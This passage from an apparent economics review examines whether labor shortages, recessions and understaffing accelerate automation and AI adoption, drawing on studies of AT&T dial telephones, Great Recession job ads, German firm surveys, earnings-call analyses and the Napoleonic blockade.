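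AT&T had good reasons to automate. Manual service became slower and needed ever more operators as cities grew, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of customers. A city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion possible connections. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the country, and operators were more than half of its staff. The company's engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

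In the late 1910s, AT&T listed a shortage of operators among its reasons for automating, along with rising wages and the complexity of manual service. One writer warned in 1930 that if AT&T kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. The company contributed to the shortage by hiring only women who met narrow requirements for background and behavior.

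But Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that cities switched to dial sooner when their employment rate was higher or rising. A citywide employment rate is a crude measure of how hard it was to hire operators. AT&T may also have decided to automate because it expected a national shortage, then started with the cities where machines saved the most. So a shortage may help explain why AT&T began automating, but it doesn't seem to explain where it automated first. The shortage also came from decades of growth in demand, not from a sudden loss of staff.

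Part of the delay was technical. In tests in the early 1900s, the automatic equipment neither saved money nor improved the service, and AT&T needed more than another decade to make it as fast and accurate as its operators. The rest of the business also depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped customers who didn't know a number. Telephones, directories and prices were all designed for calls answered by a person. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers until someone thought of printing letters next to the digits.

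Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block a machine that works well. The company carries out several activities, and each involves a task of its own, such as billing, and a central task that they all share, which here is switching calls. Each activity costs

1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β if both use the same technology

per unit of output. The saving from automating a task is α/2, and β is the benefit of having the two tasks fit together. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. If everything is manual, each activity costs 0.85. If the company automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.90, because the new switch no longer fits with the billing, the directories and everything else. If it automates all the tasks, the cost falls to 0.65, but it then has to pay for converting every activity at once.

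The same may be true of AI. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast software that fits into an existing job, such as a program that flags suspicious card payments, with software that is useful only after a company redesigns work around it. A labor shortage can make a company want the second kind sooner, but the redesign still takes time.

Organizational difficulties explain AT&T's early delay better than its later one. Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it moved fairly quickly in the cities, and 60 percent of its system was on dial by 1940. The rest took decades longer, mostly because the machines saved little money in small towns where a few operators could handle every call. AT&T converted those towns as the equipment improved or the towns grew.

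When a city of up to 100,000 people switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half. Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory inquiries and emergencies, and those who stayed were older on average, perhaps because the remaining work was harder. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that although the change was gradual, operators who were already in the job were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. Young women who came of age after the switch found other jobs, many of them in offices, and were as likely to be employed as young women had been before it.

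### How fast ordinary pressure works

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that aging from 1950 to 1990 does not predict where robots spread after 1993, whereas current aging and the aging forecast for the next decade matter equally. A robot lasts about 12 years, so it makes sense for a factory to buy one before its workers retire. Whether gradual pressure or a shock brings faster automation therefore depends on when the count starts. Gradual pressure can look faster if the count starts when the workers are gone, because some of the machines are already in place. A shock is faster if it starts when employers learn that they will lose the workers, because a shock doesn't let them put off the decision.

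The aging study also cannot show whether a fast loss of workers leads to more automation than a slow loss of the same size. Its regression is linear, so it assumes that each extra point of aging adds the same number of robots, however quickly it comes. Acemoglu and Restrepo also split their data into two periods, 1993 to 2005 and 2005 to 2014, and find that countries tended to add robots faster in the period when they aged faster. This suggests that automation responds within about a decade, but periods that long are too coarse to distinguish a shock from a trend.

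For adoption, a rough comparison is possible between the cases with dated figures.

| Technology | Pressure | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvesters, California | sudden loss of workers | 20 to 70 percent of the crop in 1 year, 99.9 percent within 5 |
| Farm equipment, flooded counties on the Mississippi | sudden loss of workers | no clear gain after 3 years, 46 percent more than predicted after 13 |
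| Cotton pickers, Southeast | gradual, few braceros to lose | 10 to 90 percent in 9 years |
| Cotton pickers, California | gradual, braceros still available | 10 to 90 percent of the crop in 12 years |
| Dial telephones, AT&T | gradual, growing demand for operators | 0 to 32 percent in 11 years, 60 percent in 21, 100 percent in 59 |

The fastest case followed a labor shock, but Mississippi planters took longer to respond to their shock than cotton growers took to mechanize under ordinary pressure. Tomato growers could buy a finished machine, while the planters still had none for picking cotton and AT&T had to rebuild its business around the switch. In these cases, the pace of automation depended at least as much on whether the machine and the operations around it were ready as on how suddenly employers lost workers.

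## Recession studies: do downturns speed up automation?

Unlike the tomato growers and Mississippi planters, employers in a recession have too few customers and can easily find workers, so they need a reason to automate other than unfilled jobs.

### Why a recession could speed up automation or slow it down

Reorganizing a business disrupts its work, which costs less in lost profit when business is slow. Suppose a packing house has to close for a month to install a sorting machine that costs 100,000 and whose future savings are worth 125,000 today. In a busy year, the closure would cost another 40,000 in lost profit, so the owner doesn't install the machine. In a recession, the closure would cost only 10,000, so the machine becomes worth installing.

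Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, list other reasons to expect the same result. Managers who have been concentrating on growth turn to efficiency, and layoffs may become less costly. Weak firms also close, leaving workers and customers to firms with newer equipment. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour developed this last argument in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (1994), but they also saw a limit to it. If fewer firms adopt new technology during a recession, old plants face less competition and more of them survive. They concluded that recessions destroy more jobs all the same. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018) put the optimistic view of recessions into the title of their paper, *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?*

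But weak demand also makes machines less useful. If the owner of the packing house expects to pack less fruit for years, the savings might be worth only 105,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the machine and the closure. Uncertainty also gives the owner a reason to wait, and the bank may refuse a loan. *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?* (Rabensteiner and Guschanski, 2025) cites evidence that weak demand and uncertainty were the main obstacles to British firms' investment after the recession of 2007–09. It also cites evidence that the hardest-hit parts of the United States had large and lasting declines in patenting during the Great Depression, mostly because inventors there had lost access to finance.

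### Routine jobs and jobless recoveries

Graetz and Michaels (2016), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, cite estimates that American employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after each recession before 1990, but by just under 1 percent after later ones. Economists call a recovery jobless when output returns to growth but employment lags behind.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu link jobless recoveries to technology in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020). They study routine jobs, such as assembly work and bookkeeping, which consist mostly of repetitive tasks with well-defined procedures. Between 1980 and 2017, the United States lost these jobs mainly around recessions rather than gradually. An earlier version of the study found that recoveries were jobless only in these occupations.

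This evidence shows when jobs disappeared, not whether machines replaced the workers. A factory that closes for lack of orders eliminates routine jobs without automating them. Economists also use "routine-biased technological change" loosely. Hershbein and Kahn, for example, include replacing American workers with cheaper labor overseas. To show that recessions speed up automation, researchers need evidence of what firms did after the layoffs.

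### Job advertisements after the Great Recession

Hershbein and Kahn looked for such evidence in nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, collected by Burning Glass Technologies. They reasoned that firms that give routine tasks to computers need people who can do the remaining work, and should therefore ask applicants for more education, experience, and computer and analytical skills.

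Hershbein and Kahn compared 381 metropolitan areas by how hard the Great Recession of 2007–09 had hit them. They predicted each area's job losses from the industries it had before the recession, rather than using actual losses, which also depend on things like people moving away. By this measure, Detroit was near the 90th percentile of severity and Pittsburgh near the 10th.

In 2007 about a third of advertisements in both cities specified a level of education. By 2010 the share had risen everywhere, but by 5.4 percentage points more in the city at the 90th percentile than in the one at the 10th. In 2015 the difference was still 4.1 points, although unemployment rates had converged long before. Experience requirements changed in almost the same way, and the differences for computer and analytical skills were about 2 points. Employers were asking for more within the same occupations, so the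 results don't just reflect a change in which jobs they advertised.

The 5.4 points are a small part of the total increase. Across all areas, the share of advertisements with an education requirement rose from 34 percent in 2007 to an average of 57 percent in 2010–15. Some of that increase may be due to the recession, and some to changes in how employers write advertisements or in which employers post them online.

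Investment rose along with the requirements. By 2012, workplaces in hard-hit areas had added 1.5 more personal computers per pre-recession employee than workplaces in less affected areas. A few extreme values inflate this figure, but the pattern remains without them. There was no such difference before the recession. In hard-hit areas, firms that invested heavily in computers also raised their skill requirements 30 to 50 percent more than firms that invested little. Hershbein and Kahn found a similar link with investment in buildings and equipment of all kinds. But these measures are broad, and a personal computer can either help an employee or replace one.

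Factories and offices responded differently. In hard-hit areas, layoffs of production workers rose sharply and employment in these jobs stayed low, with no lasting increase in skill requirements. Clerical, administrative and sales employment did not fall relative to other areas, but employers asked more of applicants and wages rose modestly. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that machines replaced factory workers, while office software required more highly skilled users. If so, the software is more like the better sorting table in the earlier example than like the optical sorter.

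### Were employers just being choosier?

Employers may also have raised their hiring requirements because high unemployment gave them more qualified applicants to choose from. A firm could demand a degree for a job that hadn't changed.

Modestino, Shoag and Ballance tested this in *Upskilling* with 36.2 million job advertisements collected by the same company. When a state's unemployment rate rose by 1 percentage point, the share of advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree rose by 0.6 percentage points within the same occupation. Requirements rose even for the same job title at the same firm. But unemployment might rise for reasons that also affect technology, so the economists looked for a change in the number of job seekers that was unrelated to technology.

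Modestino and colleagues used the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan as a natural experiment. It brought an extra 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year into the domestic labor force between 2009 and 2012. Employers raised their hiring requirements more in the states and occupations where more veterans were looking for work. The veterans' return didn't make software cheaper or better, so this is good evidence that some employers were just being choosier. The researchers estimate that the increase in job seekers explains 18 to 25 percent of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010.

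If employers were being choosier, they should have relaxed their requirements once workers became harder to find. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) found that they did between 2010 and 2014, reversing as much as 20 percent of the earlier increase in requirements. It also found that in counties where a natural gas boom drew workers away from other employers, manufacturers and farms lowered their requirements, even though the boom had not changed their technology or customers.

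Hershbein and Kahn reject choosiness as the main explanation. Their results hardly change when they control for how many educated people in each area were unemployed or leaving their jobs. They also find that 60 to 70 percent of the increase at a typical firm between 2007 and 2010 remained in 2015. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the authors suggest, because the number of job seekers explains at most a quarter of the rise. But technology doesn't necessarily explain the rest.

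### How long the difference lasted

Blair and Deming (2020), in *Structural Increases in Demand for Skill after the Great Recession*, extend the same data to 2019 and find a less persistent effect. By 2010, the share of advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree had risen about 3 percentage points more in the hardest-hit areas than in the least affected ones. The difference lasted into 2011 and then disappeared.

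The requirements did not go back down. Within the same occupation, employer and area, the share of advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree was 23 percent in 2007, 34 percent in 2010 and 37 percent in 2019. Hershbein and Kahn count any education requirement, while Blair and Deming count only bachelor's degrees and weight the advertisements to match the mix of occupations in the workforce. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

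Choosier employers could explain some of the temporary difference. Unemployment rose about 2 percentage points more in hard-hit areas, and Modestino and colleagues estimate that each point adds 0.6 points to the share of advertisements requiring a degree. That would account for about 1.2 points of the 3-point difference. This calculation is rough because it applies a state-level estimate to metropolitan areas.

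The rest could mean that hard-hit areas only brought forward a change that was coming everywhere, as the border town did in one version of the invented example. The computer data fit this reading, since by 2014 the difference between areas had shrunk from 1.5 to about 1 computer per employee and was no longer statistically significant.

The recession may also have permanently changed hiring across the whole country, including in places that suffered less. Most of the nationwide increase came between 2007 and 2010, which fits this idea. But no American city escaped the recession completely, so there is nothing to compare the national increase with. The advertisement data also begin in 2007 and have a gap in 2008 and 2009, so they can't show whether requirements were already rising before the recession.

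### Different results in Europe

Western European countries also lost routine jobs over these decades, so if technology caused the jobless recoveries in the United States, other countries should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. After 1985, output grew about 1.1 percentage points more slowly in the first year of a recovery than in earlier recoveries. Hours worked grew only 0.3 points more slowly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

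Graetz and Michaels also compared 28 industries. Those with more routine work suffered deeper recessions, but this was already true before 1985 and did not get worse afterward. The United States was an exception. In the first year of American recoveries after 1985, the growth of hours worsened by 2 points more in an industry one standard deviation more routine than average than it did in the average industry. Across all 17 countries, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Even in the United States, they found no sign that workers with a mid-level education did especially badly in routine industries, though the technological explanation would suggest that they should have.

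Their study measures employment instead of machines, so it doesn't rule out faster automation. Firms might have automated during a recession while the people they laid off quickly found other work.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski look more directly at whether the Great Recession sped up automation in 15 western European countries. They compare industries whose output fell a lot between 2007 and 2009 with those whose output fell little or grew. They use the same US industry's decline in output as an instrument, because local events, such as a wave of retirements, could affect both output and routine jobs.

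Routine jobs grew about 2 points a year faster relative to other jobs in hard-hit industries than in less affected ones. Without the instrument, the estimate is 0.8 points. Hard-hit industries did not necessarily protect their routine workers, since their total employment fell and the same result would appear if they had cut back most on managers and professionals.

The investment figures are easier to interpret. By 2010, hard-hit industries had about 3 percent less capital than if they had kept pace with other industries, and the shortfall remained statistically significant until 2013. Their stock of computers and other information technology also seems to have grown more slowly, but that estimate is very uncertain. The slower investment is the opposite of what Hershbein and Kahn found in American cities, and it supports the prediction that weak demand, uncertainty and scarce credit hold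 automation back.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski also report that work in hard-hit industries became less standardized. They take this as a sign of slower technological change, because they think computers tend to make the remaining jobs more routine. Hershbein and Kahn instead treat less routine office work as a sign of faster change, because computers take over the routine part. Both effects are possible, so changes in what people do at work are weak evidence either way unless researchers also know what equipment the firm bought.

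### Why the United States might be different

One possible reason is that American employers can lay people off more easily. If dismissing workers is expensive even in a recession, a downturn does little to make reorganization cheaper. Rabensteiner and Guschanski find some support for this within Europe. In hard-hit industries, routine jobs did worse in countries with lightly regulated labor markets, such as Denmark, than in heavily regulated ones, such as Portugal and Germany. (A sentence in their introduction says the reverse, but it contradicts their results.) The explanation also fits the United States before the 1980s, when unions were stronger and recessions did not speed up the loss of routine jobs.

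Regulation is probably not the whole explanation. If Rabensteiner and Guschanski's index of labor market freedom runs from 0 to 1, their estimates imply that a severe recession in a completely unregulated market would either have almost no effect on routine jobs or still slow their decline by about 1 point a year. Neither result matches the faster decline in the United States.

Graetz and Michaels mention other possible explanations. American firms may use information technology differently, and one study they cite found that American multinationals benefited more from it than other multinationals operating in Europe. Jobless recoveries may also have causes unrelated to machines. For example, the US government extended unemployment benefits during recent recessions, which may have made people slower to accept new jobs.

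The difference may also arise partly because the studies compare industries in Europe but cities in the United States. An industry that has lost its customers has little use for new equipment anywhere in the country, but a hard-hit city still has hospitals, banks and offices that may have money to invest and time to reorganize while business is slow. Studying cities in Europe, or industries in the United States, with the same measures of investment would help show how much of the difference is real.

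### The recession of 2020 and the market fall of 2026

The 2020 recession is a poor test of either prediction because the pandemic kept both workers and customers at home. The Chinese robot patents are better evidence about missing workers than about weak demand, since exports were booming. To separate the effects of missing workers and weak demand, researchers would have to find places that lost customers but not workers, which is difficult because the same restaurants and hotels lost both.

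It is too early to say whether the stock market fall of late 2026 has affected the adoption of AI. A fall in share prices is not the same as a recession, and Hershbein and Kahn needed job advertisements from several years after the Great Recession to judge whether its effects lasted. In theory, scarce credit in a recession should matter less for AI software that costs little to set up than for factory machines. If the software is useful only after a firm has reorganized around it, as dial telephones were at AT&T, a recession could make that reorganization cheaper, though the firm would still need to expect enough customers afterwards to justify it.

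## Firm surveys: do understaffed firms adopt more AI?

Most of the evidence so far concerns farm machines, factory equipment and office computers. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from studies that record which firms had trouble hiring and then check what those firms did. These staff shortages didn't result from an outside event such as a flood or border closure, so the understaffed firms may have had other reasons to adopt AI.

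### Unfilled posts and AI in Germany

Carioli and colleagues compared German firms' vacancies in 2017 with their use of AI in 2018. Of the 1,095 firms that had failed to fill at least one post as planned, 4.2 percent had started using AI, compared with 2.1 percent of the 1,878 firms without this problem. The comparison depends on only about 46 AI users in the first group and 40 in the second.

Part of the gap is due to firm size. A typical short-staffed firm had about 39 employees, compared with about 19 in the other group, and larger firms are more likely to use AI whatever their staffing. When Carioli and colleagues control for size, age, research spending, industry and other differences, the gap shrinks from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and is only borderline statistically significant.

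The link between understaffing and AI adoption is clearer when measured by the number of unfilled posts. A firm of average size with no unfilled posts had about a 2.4 percent chance of adopting AI. The chance was 2.2 percentage points higher for a firm with five unfilled posts, but only 0.2 points higher for a firm with five more employees. Firm size therefore doesn't fully explain the link, though unfilled posts could still be a sign that a firm is growing.

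### Do the instruments solve the problem?

Carioli and colleagues use two instruments to separate the effect of shortages from that of growth: employees of bankrupt companies in the firm's district, and average vacancies in its district and narrowly defined sector.

The table gives the estimated increase in a firm's chance of using AI, in percentage points. The figures for five posts follow from the study's coefficients. (The first of them differs slightly from the 2.2 points above because it comes from a simpler model.)

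| | Any unfilled post | Five unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in 2018, with controls | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| AI use in 2018, with controls and instruments | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| AI use in the 2021, 2023 or 2025 survey, with controls | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The 6.2-point estimate in the second row can't be right for short-staffed firms in general, because only 4.2 percent of them used AI. The margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 10 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The high estimate could also mean that the instruments are related to AI use in some way other than through shortages.

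Local vacancies could easily predict AI use even if no firm adopted AI in response to a staff shortage. For example, if the engineering firms in one district are all getting more orders, they may advertise jobs and also have the money to try new technology. The controls cover 16 broad industries but not local business growth.

The vacancy figure also seems to include each firm's own openings. It is never zero for the 1,095 short-staffed firms, although it is sometimes zero for the others. If it left out the firm's own openings, at least a few short-staffed firms should have had neighbors with no vacancies. If it does include them, the instrument partly measures the firm's own hiring and so has the same problem it was meant to solve.

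Bankruptcies are less open to that objection, but they contribute very little to the estimate because they hardly predict which firms ran short of staff. The bankruptcy figure is also a district total instead of a rate, so it tends to be higher in big cities, where firms may find it easier to get help with AI. The instruments pass a standard test of whether they lead to similar estimates, but the test could easily miss a problem because bankruptcies are such a weak instrument.

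The instruments therefore add little to the simpler estimates with controls. Those estimates show that short-staffed firms were somewhat more likely to adopt AI, but they don't show that the shortage caused the adoption.

### Which vacancies went with AI

The link appeared mainly among firms looking for university graduates or people with technical skills, such as computer scientists and engineers. Among firms whose vacancies required no degree, those with more unfilled posts were no more likely to use AI. Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms used AI to do some of the work of the highly skilled people they couldn't find. That would fit what AI does well, and it differs from the case of the tomato harvester, which replaced pickers.

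But a firm that plans to use AI may advertise for computer scientists to carry out that plan. If it struggles to find them, it counts as short-staffed, and when it later adopts AI, the shortage appears to have caused the adoption. Measuring shortages a year before AI use doesn't rule this out, since firms often start recruiting before a project begins. Carioli and colleagues acknowledge that AI can cause shortages, but they don't use their instrumental variables when they compare types of vacancy.

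The firms' uses of AI fit either explanation. About 55 percent of the users automated processes with it, which could make up for missing staff. About 54 percent put it into their products or services, which is more likely to create work for engineers than to replace them. It would help to know whether the firms that adopted AI then stopped looking for the staff they lacked.

### After the arrival of generative AI

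These results cover 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when AI often meant image recognition or a machine-learning model built for one purpose. A firm can now subscribe to a general assistant for a small monthly fee.

Carioli and colleagues therefore also checked whether the same firms reported using AI in the surveys of 2021, 2023 and 2025. Firms with any unfilled post in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report using AI. The figure was almost the same, 4.3 points, among firms that had not adopted AI by 2019, so the link is not limited to early adopters.

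This extension has no instruments, and 790 of the original firms are missing from it. It also combines the three later surveys, so it can't show whether shortages matter more or less now that generative AI is available. Carioli and colleagues also don't report how many firms were using AI by then. An extra 4 percentage points would be a lot if 10 percent of firms used AI, but not if 40 percent did.

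The size of a shortage does seem to matter. By the measure that counts unfilled posts, one unfilled post adds about 2.1 points and five add 4.7. The paper concludes that having any shortage matters more than its size, because the coefficient for having any shortage is larger, but the two coefficients are in different units.

The extension relates shortages in 2017 to AI use up to seven years later. Some of these firms may have been short of staff the whole time, and others may tend both to hire ambitiously and to favor new technology. In either case, their adoption of AI would not be a response to a sudden shock.

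### What executives tell investors

Economists have searched transcripts of large American companies' quarterly investor calls for mentions of labor problems. In *Does Worker Scarcity Spur Investment, Automation and Productivity?*, Dueholm, Kalyani and Ozkan (2024) found that higher wages and hiring difficulties had led some firms to invest in automation. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, firms that mentioned labor shortages were also more likely to mention automation and to invest more. Labor productivity later rose in short-staffed industries with a lot of manual work.

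Two of the three economists, Kalyani and Ozkan (2025), developed this work in *Theory Meets Textual Analysis*, using about 248,000 calls from 2002 to 2025. They counted sentences about labor costs, shortages, hiring and related topics, and weighted each topic by how well it predicted a rise in the share of revenue that a firm spent on materials. They used materials spending because a firm whose labor becomes expensive should rely more on other inputs.

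When this measure of labor cost pressure rose by 1 point, or about half a standard deviation, capital spending over the following year was 2.6 percent higher. The increase was 4.2 percent in industries with the most routine manual work and about 2 percent in others. Three years later, sales per employee were also nearly 1 percent higher in the industries with the most routine manual work, but showed no clear change in those with little.

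Sales per employee can rise without new machines, for example if a firm raises its prices or can't replace people who leave. Higher prices are an unlikely explanation in factories, because Kalyani and Ozkan find that manufacturers hardly passed higher labor costs on to customers. Unfilled jobs could still explain some of the increase.

The study is better evidence about expensive labor than about unfilled jobs. Talk of higher labor costs predicted the shift toward materials, but talk of shortages was not a statistically significant predictor once the model included costs. The study therefore mostly supports the finding from long-run studies of wages that expensive labor encourages investment in machines.

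Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, come closer to measuring shortages. They trained a language model to recognize sentences about difficulty hiring, even when executives didn't use obvious words such as "shortage". They applied it to 119,004 call transcripts from 4,261 companies between 2005 and 2021, and measured the share of such sentences for each company each year. This measure also includes talk of wage pressure, so it doesn't fully separate shortages from high wages.

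Companies that talked more about labor shortages on earnings calls spent more on equipment and research the next year and had fewer employees per million dollars of assets. Over three years they also obtained more patents for production processes, but not clearly more patents of other kinds. They hired more AI specialists and obtained more AI patents. This study is the only one of the earnings-call studies with results on AI, and its data also end before ChatGPT's release.

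The AI results have the same weakness as the German ones. A company that wants to build AI products will complain that engineers are hard to hire, and will then hire as many as it can. The process patents are stronger evidence that shortages lead to automation, because expansion alone gives a company less reason to invent a new production method. But some process patents save energy or materials instead of replacing workers.

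Companies adapted to labor shortages but still did worse. Stock returns over the next year were about 0.55 percentage points lower for a company at the 75th percentile of shortages than for one at the 25th, and profits were slightly lower. Companies with less access to finance invested less in labor-saving technology and raised wages more, which supports the prediction that a recession can hold back automation if banks stop lending.

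### Sudden or repeated shortages

Harford and colleagues also found that companies that had repeatedly reported shortages increased research and process patents more than companies that hadn't. An earlier draft, *Firm-Level Labor-Shortage Exposure* (2023), found the same for equipment spending and for cuts in staff relative to assets. These results suggest that lasting scarcity leads to more automation than a single bad year does, which fits the worked example in which a brief rise in wages did not justify buying a machine.

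Harford and colleagues examined two sudden events in the draft. After the US government tightened immigration policy in 2017, talk of shortages rose in companies that relied heavily on labor, compared with others in the same industry. The increase was about a third of the average level. Talk of shortages also rose in states with stricter COVID-19 lockdowns. The researchers used these events to check that their measure worked, but did not test whether the affected companies automated sooner. That test would be valuable because the events removed workers for reasons unrelated to any company's plans for AI.

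### Why firms say they adopt AI

Few British businesses give staff shortages as a main reason for their interest in AI, though managers might be expected to mention shortages if they were a major cause of adoption. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) reports the main reasons that 942 businesses gave in early 2025. Efficiency or productivity came first at 65 percent, followed by helping employees with their work at 16 percent. Cutting costs, keeping up with technology and competing with other firms each got 12 percent. Staff shortages do not appear in the published chart, which includes every answer that at least 5 percent of businesses gave.

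PYMNTS's *34% of CFOs Say Productivity Is the Top Reason for AI Adoption* reports that 34 percent of finance chiefs at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue named higher output as their top reason for adopting AI, while 24 percent named staying competitive and 19 percent named better decisions. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* likewise finds that firms' main aim is to become more productive, not to cut staff.

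But "efficiency" is a vague answer. A manager might give it whether they bought software because nobody would take a bookkeeping job or because they planned to dismiss the bookkeeper. These surveys show that few managers think of AI mainly as a remedy for shortages, but they can't show how many would have waited longer if hiring had been easy.

HRreview's *AI adoption accelerates as employers rethink workforce size* describes a survey in which two in five employers said they didn't have enough staff to get the work done, and two in five said they increasingly relied on AI to raise productivity instead of hiring more people. HRreview presents the lack of staff as part of the reason employers are interested in technology. But the two answers may have come from different employers, and a firm that uses AI instead of hiring may be saving money rather than coping with a shortage.

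AI can also spread quickly without a sudden loss of workers. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais found that over half of the small and medium-sized British firms they surveyed in early 2026 used AI, up from about a third in 2025. Most used general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. British employers had no loss of workers that year comparable to the loss of the braceros, so the increase is more likely due to AI software improving and becoming better known. The government survey put adoption at only 16 percent in early 2025, another sign that these figures depend heavily on which firms answer.

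Price is no longer much of an obstacle for simple uses. In the government survey, 27 percent of the businesses using AI had spent nothing on it in 2024. One small construction firm said of ready-made software that "you can pick it up and drop it". The most common barrier was that businesses saw no need for AI, and a labor shortage could create that need. A firm that has never looked for software to do its paperwork may start looking when the office manager leaves and nobody applies for the job.

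### Singapore's tight labor market

Singapore has an aging workforce and has long had few spare workers. Its government promotes AI partly to address this, but most firms there have not adopted it. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports on a Ministry of Manpower survey of 2,560 private employers between January and March 2026. The reported adoption rate is 28.5 percent, but this includes 7.4 percent that were only planning to use AI. About 21 percent were using or testing it, and 3.8 percent had built it into their work processes.

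This is weak evidence against an effect of shortages. Soon doesn't compare short-staffed firms with others, and adoption in Singapore might have been even lower if workers had been plentiful. The shortage is also long-standing, so it is an ordinary pressure rather than a shock.

The differences between industries are more informative. In Singapore, 74 percent of information and communications firms counted as adopters, compared with 22 percent of food and beverage firms. Harford and colleagues found that restaurants and bars were among the American industries that talked most about shortages during the pandemic. Although the data come from different countries, the contrast suggests that a shortage of cooks and waiters does little to spread AI when the software can't cook or serve food. Among Singaporean firms using or testing AI, 82 percent said it affected managers and professionals, and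 only 17 percent said it affected production workers, drivers, cleaners and laborers. Restaurants may be in much the same position as the lettuce growers who had no machine to buy.

### When the missing workers are the ones who install AI

A shortage can also slow adoption, because firms need workers to set up the new technology. In the worked example, a firm that could easily rehire gained about 7,200 from using AI software during a two-year rise in wages, after the 5,000 setup cost. If scarce specialists raised the setup cost above about 12,200, the firm would not buy the software. If they cost no more but took a year to arrive, the gain would fall to about 1,400, because half the period of high wages would be over. Such delays reduce the gain most when a shortage is sudden and short.

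Many firms say a lack of skilled staff makes it harder to adopt AI. In Singapore, 42.4 percent of firms named it as an obstacle, second to cost (44.9 percent). Limited AI skills were also one of the two most common barriers named by British businesses. Carioli and colleagues cite a 2019 German survey in which difficulty finding qualified people was the leading barrier to innovation in general. About 18 percent of firms called it a major obstacle, and 15 percent said it had delayed projects.

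But these answers don't show that firms short of specialists adopt less AI. In Soon's survey, 53.5 percent of firms with more than 500 employees reported a lack of skilled staff, compared with 42.1 percent of those with fewer than 200. Yet 76 percent of the large firms counted as adopters, compared with 24 percent of firms with fewer than 25 employees. Firms may notice that they lack specialists only once they try something ambitious. This could also explain why shortages of technical staff were associated with more AI use in Germany.

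A lack of specialists may affect how well AI works more than whether firms try it. S&P Global finds that only 37 percent of the AI projects firms started in the past year are running and delivering value. It also says that problems with trust, data and skills limit how much labor AI can replace. Counts of adopters may therefore overstate how much work short-staffed firms have handed to AI.

Davies (2026), in a *Financial Times* article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, reports that rising costs and worsening labor shortages are pushing American factories and warehouses to automate. Companies across North America ordered about 11,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier. In the United States alone, installations grew by 12 percent in 2025, to nearly 38,500, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Robot Installations Rose 12% in 2025* (2026).

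It is hard to say how much of the increase in orders is due to shortages. The article's strongest statement about shortages comes from the head of Agility, which makes humanoid robots and benefits if customers believe that statement. Davies also says robots have become practical for much smaller firms, partly because engineers can now train them in virtual environments. The labor pressure is mostly gradual, since older workers are retiring and younger ones don't want their jobs.

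The technicians who install and maintain automated systems are also scarcer than almost any other skilled tradespeople, according to an index that Davies cites. A general shortage of skilled workers can therefore increase orders for robots while delaying their installation, so it may take time for a rise in orders to result in automated work.

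## Follow-up studies: does a temporary shock leave a lasting change?

A test of lock-in requires a temporary shock and a technology that users could have abandoned after the shock ended. The bracero exclusion and the Mississippi flood don't meet the first condition, because the workers that farms lost did not come back.

Researchers have studied the aftermath of several temporary shocks, but most of these took away imports, materials, train stations or buildings rather than workers. These studies can show how a temporary shock comes to have lasting effects, but not how often labor shortages have such effects. Threshing machines in England come closest to a direct test, because farmers bought them while workers were scarce and still had them when workers were plentiful.

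### Skills and knowledge

During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, the French Empire closed its ports to British goods. Some still got in, but traders had to use longer and more expensive routes. Goods for northern France had to go through Germany or southern Europe, while the routes to southern France hardly changed. Northern cotton spinners therefore gained more protection from British competition than southern ones did. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to test whether a few years of protection had lasting effects.

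France had been slow to mechanize. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, compared with about 18,000 in Britain. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers, so French manufacturers could get blueprints but little practical know-how.

Juhász collected the number of mechanical spindles in each French region from handwritten industrial surveys, and reconstructed trade routes from a shipping newspaper. Spinning capacity grew more in regions where the blockade raised the cost of trading with Britain more. The difference in growth between a region at the 25th percentile of the shock and one at the 75th was about as large as the average region's entire capacity at the end of the blockade. The lead lasted for decades, and each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three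 extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The lead didn't necessarily grow relative to the size of the industry, because the whole French industry was expanding.

The lead may well have lasted because people got better at mechanical spinning by doing it. Early English cotton mills looked very similar partly because only one man, a Mr. Lowe of Nottingham, had enough experience to build their gearing. The blockade gave northern France time to acquire people with such experience. Thirty years later, firms were more productive in regions with more spinning. But firms can also benefit from being close to suppliers and customers, and Juhász's data can't fully separate this from learning. Sunk costs can't explain the lasting lead, because a jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and wore out in about ten years, so manufacturers had replaced the wartime machines long before 1887.

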